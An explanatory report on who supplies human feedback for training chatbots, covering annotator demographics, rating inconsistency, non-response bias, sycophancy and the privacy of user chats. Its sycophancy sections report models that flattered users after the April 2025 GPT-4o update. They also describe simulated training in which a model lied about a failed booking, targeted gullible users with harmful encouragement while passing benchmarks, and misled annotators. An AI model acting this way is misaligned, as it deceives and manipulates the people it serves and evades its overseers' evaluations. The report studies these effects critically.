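The most detailed figures come from early projects. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI gave its labelers an optional, anonymous survey and found that they were more likely to be White and American. Others later published similar surveys, including DeepMind for its 2022 chatbot Sparrow. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares these figures with those for its own collection of rated conversations.

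| Project | People surveyed | From the United States | With a university degree | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries (2020) | 21 | 60% | 85% | 0% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | 17% | 89% | 0% |
| Anthropic's assistant data (2022) | 28 | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) | 533 | 0% (all from the United Kingdom) | 100% | 3% |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 26% | 59% | 7% |

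Only 19 of about 40 InstructGPT contractors answered the demographic survey. Of those 19, 22% were from the Philippines, 22% were from Bangladesh, and nearly three quarters were under 35. These figures may not describe the whole team. The 28 people in Anthropic's row supplied more than 80% of its feedback.

OpenAI kept its team small to make it easier to communicate closely with contractors who worked on the task full-time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the team was "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them. The data was almost entirely in English. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, though some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in other languages.

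Developers have disclosed less about recent models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most described the form of the labelling task but gave little information about how the company chose and trained annotators or how their backgrounds might affect the labels. The training summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 don't fill this gap. For most current models, the public therefore can't tell how much the annotators resemble the users.

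### PRISM's attempt at a broader sample

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. Participants described their background and values, then talked with language models on subjects of their choice. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. In all, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

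PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Like the contractors who supplied Anthropic's 2022 data, they judged answers to their own prompts, so PRISM can show how judgments vary between people but not how well one person judges for another.

According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, the recruits included 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, chosen to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in each country that had at least one eligible worker, with quotas to keep any one country from dominating. To be eligible, workers had to be fluent in English and live in the country where they were born. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa.

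PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but live in only 38, and almost half live in the United States or the United Kingdom. None reported living in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil, all among the world's most populous countries. About 65% are White. A developer who wanted PRISM to match a worldwide user base could give more weight to participants from underrepresented countries, but this wouldn't help with countries that have no participants.

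*PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset for adapting models to particular countries, describes PRISM as heavily skewed toward Western countries and lacking diversity of values. It instead uses the larger Community Alignment dataset for comparison, because that dataset has tens of thousands of examples each from India and Brazil.

About 16% of PRISM participants had not used a language model, or weren't sure whether they had. Their views matter if the target population is the general public, but not if it is current users.

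### How much the choice of people matters

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to rank the 21 models, both overall and within different groups of participants. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants born in Asia, Mistral-7b seven places higher among those born in Africa, and PaLM 2 four places lower among Americans. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, since only 60 participants were born in Asia and random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings. Rankings also varied by subject. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in those with no set theme.

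The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody:

1. They drew a group at random from the British or American sample. Some groups reflected the whole sample and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others had 100 members who were all men, all White or all at least 45 years old.
2. The group's highest-rated model became the model for everyone.
3. The researchers measured how highly the rest of the population rated that model and how often people had chosen it as their favourite.
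4. They repeated the draw many times.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people rated lower on average. Groups of American men made worse choices for the whole American sample than mixed groups of the same size, and restricted groups tended to make worse choices for people outside them.

Groups of White Americans were an exception. The American sample as a whole rated their choices higher on average than those of mixed groups, but non-White participants rated them lower. White participants were the majority, so their higher ratings could outweigh the lower ones in the average. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White groups.

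In the American sample, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared among the four opening answers. A more representative panel can produce a better compromise, but any single model will still be the wrong choice for many people.

Someone's background is a weak predictor of how they will judge a specific prompt. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Prolific participants in the United States to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues note that the study's design limits how much traits could explain, because most of the variation was between prompts.

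Small effects can still shift an average rating if the panel is lopsided. More educated participants gave lower harm ratings, as did men and liberals, while people who had seen more abuse online gave higher ones. All of DeepMind's surveyed annotators had a degree, so the Sparrow project may have underestimated how harmful a more varied group would find some answers, though probably not by much.

### Are annotators' answers preferences at all?

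Matching a panel to the users helps only if the panel's answers express opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that many answers may not. They draw on decades of survey research, in particular a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on many policy issues people's answers at one time barely predicted their answers at another. He called such answers non-attitudes. In other cases people form a view only when asked, so it depends on the question's wording or on whatever comes to mind. People may also understand a word such as "helpful" differently, and asking them again won't reveal this because each person applies their own meaning consistently.

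Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of these problems in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM they compared pairs of ratings that the same person had given to nearly identical prompts and answers, and about 20% of the pairs differed by at least 15 points. They then examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by that much even though the prompt, answer and model were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as views formed on the spot. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

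The 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. Some of the difference may also come from the slider, since Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise. But the participants wrote these prompts themselves, so writing a prompt evidently doesn't guarantee a stable opinion of the answer, particularly when someone types a greeting for a paid study and has no use for the reply.

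PluriHarms compared ratings for three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. The figure was 5% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Some participants may have seen a real difference between the paired prompts.

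### Does removing inconsistent annotators change 18.6% of harm labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms, but the appendix to their paper does not support this figure.

The researchers scored each annotator for inconsistency and split the group into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew panels of five people and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They did this with all annotators and then with each half separately. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and 11 with the less consistent half.

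Removing the inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the verdict on 17 of its 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the inconsistent ones changed it on 11 (7.3%). These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine both comparisons.

Even 11.3% is probably higher than a developer would see in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues designed 84% of their prompts to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in ratings can reverse a majority. Dropping half of the annotators at random would also change some verdicts.

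The inconsistency score is also questionable. It measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, relative to how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Suppose one annotator rates every privacy prompt 80 and every prompt about money 20, while another judges each prompt by how dangerous the request is, whatever its theme. The first annotator scores 0 because their ratings don't vary within a theme. The second scores about 1 because their ratings vary as much within a theme as across random sets of prompts. The researchers interpret a score of about 1 as a sign of weak preferences or none, but the second annotator may be reading more carefully than the first.

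The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the less consistent half therefore makes the panel stricter, whether or not it makes the labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent, so a developer couldn't avoid inconsistency by recruiting different kinds of people. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

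### Who votes without being paid?

Users volunteer feedback on very few answers. As reported earlier, users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand, and programmers in Copilot Arena voted on about one suggestion in 390. These are shares of answers, so the share of people who give feedback at least once could be much higher.

Chatbot Arena's public data doesn't show who the visitors are. Kirk and colleagues describe the site as drawing on a narrow community and a narrow range of subjects, mostly coding and other tasks. They say the same of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, the two collections behind most of the research on follow-up messages described earlier, and they associate all three with Hugging Face Spaces, where AI developers host demonstrations. Research on how users complain to chatbots therefore relies largely on people who follow AI closely enough to find such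 a site.

PRISM's survey gives a rough idea of how a broader group uses language models. Of the 1,253 participants who had used one, 49% had used it for research, 37% for professional work, 31% for creative writing and 27% for programming or technical help. About 10% had asked for medical guidance and 8% for relationship advice. These are shares of people, not prompts, and they date from late 2023, so they don't measure exactly how much Arena overrepresents programming. They do suggest that most people's needs are outside programming.

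Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Arena's votes and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, while open models such as Zephyr-7b did significantly better. This may be partly because the two groups of people differ, but PRISM also paid its participants and encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial issues. It also asked models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which limited the advantage that longer answers have with Arena's voters. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed.

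### Why the people who click are different

Users who click a thumbs button may differ from those who don't, so even honest clicks may not represent all users. Statisticians call this non-response bias.

Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot and 20% of them are dissatisfied. Dissatisfied users have more reason to react, so suppose 3% of them click a thumbs button, compared with 0.5% of satisfied users. The developer receives 600 thumbs-down (3% of 20,000) and 400 thumbs-up (0.5% of 80,000). Thumbs-down make up 60% of the clicks, three times the share of users who are dissatisfied.

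Collecting more clicks would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. With 1,000 clicks, the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points, so the developer would conclude that between 57% and 63% of users are dissatisfied. With ten million users, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points around the same wrong figure. Removing careless voters wouldn't help either, because everyone in the example answered truthfully.

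The bias can also run the other way, because users who give up in frustration may leave without clicking anything.

### When weighting repairs the bias

If the developer knows how likely each kind of user is to respond, it can count each click as representing several people. A dissatisfied user who clicks represents 1/0.03, or about 33 users, and a satisfied one represents 1/0.005, or 200. The estimated share of dissatisfied users is then

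$$\frac{600/0.03}{600/0.03 + 400/0.005} = \frac{20{,}000}{100{,}000} = 20\%$$

which is correct. But a developer can know these two response rates only if it already knows how many people are satisfied, and then it doesn't need the clicks.

In practice, developers can weight by characteristics they have on record, such as the user's country or type of account. Suppose 20,000 of the users pay for the chatbot and 80,000 use it for free. Paying users click 3% of the time and free users 0.5%, whether or not they are satisfied. If 10% of paying users and 22.5% of free users are dissatisfied, the overall share of dissatisfied users is again 20%.

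The developer receives 600 clicks from paying users, of which 60 report dissatisfaction, and 400 from free users, of which 90 do. The raw share is 150 of 1,000, or 15%. The developer knows both groups' response rates from its records, so it can weight each paying user's click by 33 and each free user's by 200. The 150 complaints then represent 20,000 people, which gives the correct 20%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 400 free users now determine most of the result. The 1,000 weighted clicks are about as informative as a random sample of 600.

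### When it fails

Weighting by account type works in this example because satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same account type click at the same rate. In the first example, satisfaction itself affected who clicked. If paying and free users there were equally likely to be satisfied, 1% of each group would click, so both groups would get the same weight and the estimate would stay at 60%.

The same problem can reverse a preference between two answers. In the spreadsheet example, 60% of requesters are novices and 40% are experts, and the explained answer, A, would get 57% of the votes if every requester voted. If 1% of novices and 3% of experts vote, perhaps because experts are more confident in their judgment, then 10,000 requesters produce 60 novice votes and 120 expert votes. A gets 69 of those 180 votes, or 38%.

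A developer who recorded each requester's level of experience could weight the votes and recover the 57%. If the developer recorded only the country, and experts were spread evenly across countries, the result would remain 38%. Hired annotators who all assumed a novice had asked would choose A 85% of the time. They would exaggerate A's popularity but still pick the answer that most requesters want, so in such a case they represent the users better than the users who volunteer.

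Developers can't tell from the clicks alone whether they are in this situation. If they assume nothing about the 99% of users who didn't click, the 600 complaints in the first example show only that between 0.6% and 99.6% of users are dissatisfied. A small random sample with a high response rate narrows this range far more than a large number of voluntary clicks. Suppose a developer chose 1,000 users at random, 700 answered, and 140 of those were dissatisfied. The share of dissatisfied users among the 1,000 would then be between 14% and 44%, whatever the other 300 thought. The developer would probably have to pay to get that many answers.

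## When is the requester a worse judge than an outsider?

Requesters know what they need, but most people dislike being contradicted, and many ask a question because they don't know the answer. Either can lead them to reward answers that mislead or harm them, so a developer could collect votes from a perfectly representative sample of users and still train a worse chatbot. The best-known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

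### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the updated model praised everything they said. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't say who or what supplies the primary signal, so the incident can't be treated as a comparison of users with hired annotators.

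The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial, but changes like these can still do harm in combination. Suppose the primary signal puts a frank answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of two changes raises the flattering answer by 0.6 points. Either change alone leaves the frank answer 0.4 ahead, but both together put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead, and training then favours it.

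Neither of OpenAI's accounts isolates the effect of the thumbs signal by describing a model trained with every other change, so thumbs data is only a suspected contributor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a firmer verdict. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times and report that OpenAI's teams blamed the training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself sycophantic, so the April changes can't account for all of the flattery.

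### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve live users, mostly looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

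The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off and validated users with over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured users' approval, through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the model had been trained partly on that approval. The warning came from employees, who were outsiders in the sense that they were not relying on the answers.

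Users did object once the update reached everyone. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed the flattery and reacted against it, some by using the chatbot only for practical tasks. People who withdraw from conversation probably also rate fewer conversations, so a larger share of the ratings would come from people who enjoy the flattery.

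OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates before release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Users still judge their own satisfaction, but they do so later, when they may know how the advice turned out.

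### User signals after the rollback

Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts expected the problem to persist. They thought targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but a full solution would require more substantial changes to how companies train models.

OpenAI continued to use signals from users. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, has a router that decides which model should answer each message. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card*, the company continuously trains the router on when users switch models, how often they prefer the responses, and measured correctness. The card's description of the router doesn't cover whether these signals also shape what the models write.

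Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. A company under this pressure has a reason to reward responses that users approve of, even when it knows the risk.

The latest results are more encouraging. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, says that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Researchers outside the company also found that later models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were safer or less likely to reinforce delusions. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from changes in how OpenAI uses feedback.

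### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated user approval to isolate its effect. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training, and had it talk with simulated users. Another language model rated the exchanges thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the liked answers more likely and the disliked ones less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

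| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error, which the user can't see | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after the user tries it | To leave out the drawbacks |
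| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared after a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which the researchers considered unrealistic, especially for therapy, so they reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users who were easy to win over and the rest rewarding sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to treat the others properly. It identified the 2% from cues in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the background did not state that they were gullible.

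Tests that average over many users can miss harmful behaviour towards a few of them. In the version with 2% of such users, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and instead steered people away from making one.

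Williams and colleagues argue that hired annotators are harder to exploit because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn only what pleases annotators on average. Annotators who talk with the model and judge its replies, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022, are an exception because the conversation reveals something about them. In the spreadsheet example, information about the requester's background let the model give novices and experts different answers, but the same information also lets a model learn which requesters it can flatter.

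Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows how training responds to bad feedback but not how much bad feedback real users give. They did not test real users, partly because exposing them to a manipulative model could be unethical.

A similar trade-off appeared in newer simulations with audiences, who receive a message without asking for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% increase in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These increases occurred even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

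One result favours the user's judgment. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared small assistants trained on a simulated user's own reward with assistants trained on an outside judge's. Those trained on the user's reward met more of the requirements on checklists for 1,024 tasks and took less computing power to train. Such checklists are a good test of usefulness but could easily miss flattery. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains assistants with simulated users, similarly cautions that higher rewards don't guarantee a benefit to users, particularly when the assistant's task is to persuade them.

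### Errors the requester cannot see

In the booking task, users gave a false answer a good rating because they couldn't see the failure. A requester who lacks expertise may miss a failure for much the same reason. Suppose the novice with the spreadsheet gets a formula that treats "Ann Lee" and "Ann Lee" followed by a space as two different people. The list looks tidy, so the novice presses thumbs-up. An annotator who knows spreadsheets could have caught the mistake without knowing anything about the novice.

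Some research suggests that requesters misjudge answers often enough to matter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which sycophantic models misled novices who were solving problems. Hired evaluators can also be misled. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead external annotators into giving wrong feedback on factual and coding questions. Using outsiders therefore doesn't guarantee expertise, which depends on whom the developer hires.

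Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied a fault that is harder to notice than a factual error. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one in its default style, as a close friend and as a therapist. They then recorded three kinds of behaviour in the answers:

- Soothing, such as telling the person that their feelings are understandable
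- Reframing, such as offering another interpretation of what happened
- Endorsing, such as agreeing with the person's account of who was to blame

The friend and therapist roles both produced more soothing than the default. The friend role endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist role did the opposite. Endorsement is sometimes warranted, since some people have been treated badly. But the chatbot may treat one side of a story as settled and strengthen an interpretation that is making the person miserable.

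The researchers then asked 94 American adults on Prolific to judge 90 of the answers, with about three people per answer. Two annotators with clinical training had independently coded 60 of these answers. In the 30 instances where both annotators had found a type of endorsement, the majority of lay raters found it in 18, or 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). The majority correctly reported its absence 86% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 4, the lay raters gave the friend's answers 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference that could be due to chance.

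Labels from these raters would therefore do little to encourage or discourage endorsement by a model. The clinical standard is also uncertain, because the two trained annotators agreed only moderately on endorsement (kappa = 0.40).

Despite the paper's title, the lay raters were outsiders too, since they had not written the posts and had no stake in who was to blame. The original posters knew more about what had happened, which might help them notice an answer that took their side too readily, but they might also have been more pleased by it. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger. Whether a person who likes such an answer should have the final say is a separate question of values.

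*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests that requesters often favor responses that please them. The 11 leading models studied affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophancy also increased people's trust in the models, and the researchers warn that positive feedback from these users could make models more sycophantic.

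### Do hired annotators reward agreement less?

Hired annotators also reward agreement with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis of existing human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. The 2026 paper also points out that annotators who work under the same conditions can share a bias, which checking whether they agree with each other won't reveal.

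The important question is how much each source of labels favours answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied how a bias in labels affects a model's behaviour when it can either agree with a user's false belief or correct it. They proved that light training makes agreement more common if, among the starting model's answers, those that agree score higher on average than those that correct. Heavier training raises the odds of agreement further, and a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can then make agreement more common even if corrections score higher on average.

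Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and the two answers' scores differ by the log-odds of the labels. The table uses the formulas from the spreadsheet example to show how often the trained model agrees with the belief under a light penalty for departing from the starting model (β = 0.1) and a heavier one (β = 1).

| Labels that favour the agreeing answer | Agreement after training, β = 1 | Agreement after training, β = 0.1 |
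|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 5% |
| 52% | 32% | 49% |
| 60% | 39% | 96% |

If hired annotators chose the agreeing answer 52% of the time and requesters 60%, training on either group's labels would make the model more sycophantic. With the light penalty, this 8-point gap in the labels would become a 47-point gap in the model's behaviour. Judges who preferred the correction slightly more often than not would nearly eliminate the sycophancy. These percentages are invented, and a developer would need to measure the real ones.

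In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, set just high enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

Preference labels are not the only cause of sycophancy, whoever supplies them. Yang and colleagues tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, models learn to imitate example answers. At the end of that imitation stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

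*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 snapshots of 30 models in training. In one test, a person admits to putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers give the model a prewritten verdict that this was wrong, and the user replies that they are fairly confident it was acceptable. Most models already tended to back down before the later stages of training began. Those stages typically changed the average tendency by about 11 percentage points, up in some models and down in others, but they had a much stronger effect on which questions a model backed down on. A developer who switches from hired annotators to users could therefore make a model back down on new questions while barely changing its average score.

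None of these studies had requesters and hired annotators judge the same answers for flattery or error. The nearest comparison is Meta's experiment with heart reactions. Giving users' hearts more weight lowered the answers' scores from a reward model trained mainly on expert annotators' labels. Like users' complaints about justified refusals, this suggests that users' approval can conflict with expert judgment. But hearts record only praise, so a model trained on them may be a worse judge than users would be if asked to compare two answers carefully.

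## What does collecting labels from real users cost in privacy?

A requester's label is useful because the requester knows things that the prompt leaves out, and many of those things are private. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students tended to disclose sensitive information if they thought the chatbot needed it for a good answer.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft an email to their manager, Priya, requesting two weeks off to look after a brother who is starting treatment for alcoholism. The chatbot writes two drafts and the user picks the shorter one. The developer may then hold three kinds of information:

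- The vote, which in this case reveals only a taste for short emails. A vote between two answers about abortion would reveal more.
- The prompt and the rest of the conversation, including anything the user mentioned earlier about money, health or work.
- Facts about other people. Priya and the brother are now in the developer's records, although neither of them agreed to its terms.

### How often chats contain personal information

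To measure the loss of privacy, researchers have asked people to donate their ChatGPT histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected them from 300 regular users in the United States and four EU countries. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used donations from more than a thousand people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) searched the same donations for health information. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) instead examined WildChat, the public collection used in much of the research on follow-up messages.

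| Study | Material | What counted | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | 138,000 conversations | Any personal data | 35% of conversations, 22% of exchanges |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million messages | Any personal information | 34.5% of messages |
| Zaman and Hoque | 179,057 conversations | Personal health information | 21.3% of conversations |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 WildChat conversations in English | Names, addresses and other identifiers | Over 70% of queries |

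These figures are approximate because software did the counting. When Karnam and colleagues checked 50 conversations by hand, GPT-4o's labels for personal data were 79% accurate. The WildChat figure is probably too high because the software flagged possibly fictional names in stories and counted some code as web addresses. The health figure includes mentions of diet, exercise and sleep. Only 3.6% of conversations posed a high or extreme risk, for example by combining a stigmatised condition with a precise location. But the donated histories may understate the problem, because people with the most to hide were probably the least willing to donate.

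Much of the information is about other people. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, details about family and friends were the second most common kind, just behind locations.

Removing names does not make a chat history anonymous. Zaman and Garimella deleted the messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to infer these facts from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when every guess is right. The model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.26 and 0.52 for always guessing the most common answer. It did less well on age, at 0.51, and recognised only half of the women. Country and gender are not enough to identify someone, but they narrow the search, and the remaining messages may still describe an unusual job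 or illness.

### What happened to chats that became public

WildChat's maintainers used software to remove personal information, but Mireshghallah and colleagues still found a real passport number, access keys for online services, a recommendation letter that gave a student's mark, and a work email reporting the terms that a named person had accepted. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive topics, such as drug use or sexual preferences, which this kind of software isn't designed to detect.

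WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but the student and the person in the email did not. Anyone who trains on the collection, as the projects that turned users' complaints into labels did, may be training on personal details like theirs. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) summarises similar findings for LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share.

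Other chats became public because of how a product worked. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that when ChatGPT users shared a chat with someone, OpenAI made it available to search engines. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash. Meta's AI app displayed shared chats in a public feed, often without users realising it, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations*.

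A bug in Meta's system could expose chats that nobody had shared. The system numbered each query that a user had edited to get a new answer, and a researcher found that he could access other people's queries by changing the number. Edits and regenerations give developers useful implicit feedback, but companies have to store them securely.

### Who reads the conversation

A hired annotator has to read a real user's prompt to judge an answer to it. Fortune (2025) relays a Business Insider report based on interviews with four contractors who reviewed chats with Meta's AI. Meta had hired them through Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier. They said they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including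 Selfies* adds that two of them had also seen selfies. Four accounts are too few to establish how often this happens.

Meta said it deliberately limits the personal information contractors can see, according to Fortune China (2025). It added that contractors who work on personalising its AI may see some of this information, as its published terms allow. This exception is hard to avoid, because any context that improves contractors' labels also reveals more about users.

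Google also uses outside reviewers, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026. Reviewers, some of whom work for other companies, read a subset of chats, assess whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to these companies, but the text can still identify someone. Google warns users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

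When users judge answers to their own prompts, no outside reader needs to see the conversation. The developer still has to store the prompt and the answers, because a reward model can't learn from the vote alone. Stored chats can leak. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines chatbots as a source of mental health support, points out that chats can be subpoenaed and lack the legal confidentiality of a conversation with a clinician.

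Personalised training requires storing even more user data. The spreadsheet example showed that requesters' labels help most when the reward model has information about each requester, and a chatbot's memory is an obvious source of it. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of its memory entries without the user explicitly asking. It also tended to record passing symptoms as permanent diagnoses, so a developer who used such profiles would be storing sensitive claims that might be false.

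Contractors who write their own prompts avoid exposing any user, but they are not true requesters.

### What developers' terms allow

King and colleagues compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Some kept the chats indefinitely, and some offered no way to opt out.

A few months later, Anthropic began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 28 August 2025). Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose, and after that they couldn't continue using Claude until they did. The change covered only new or resumed chats, and Anthropic doesn't use deleted conversations for future training.

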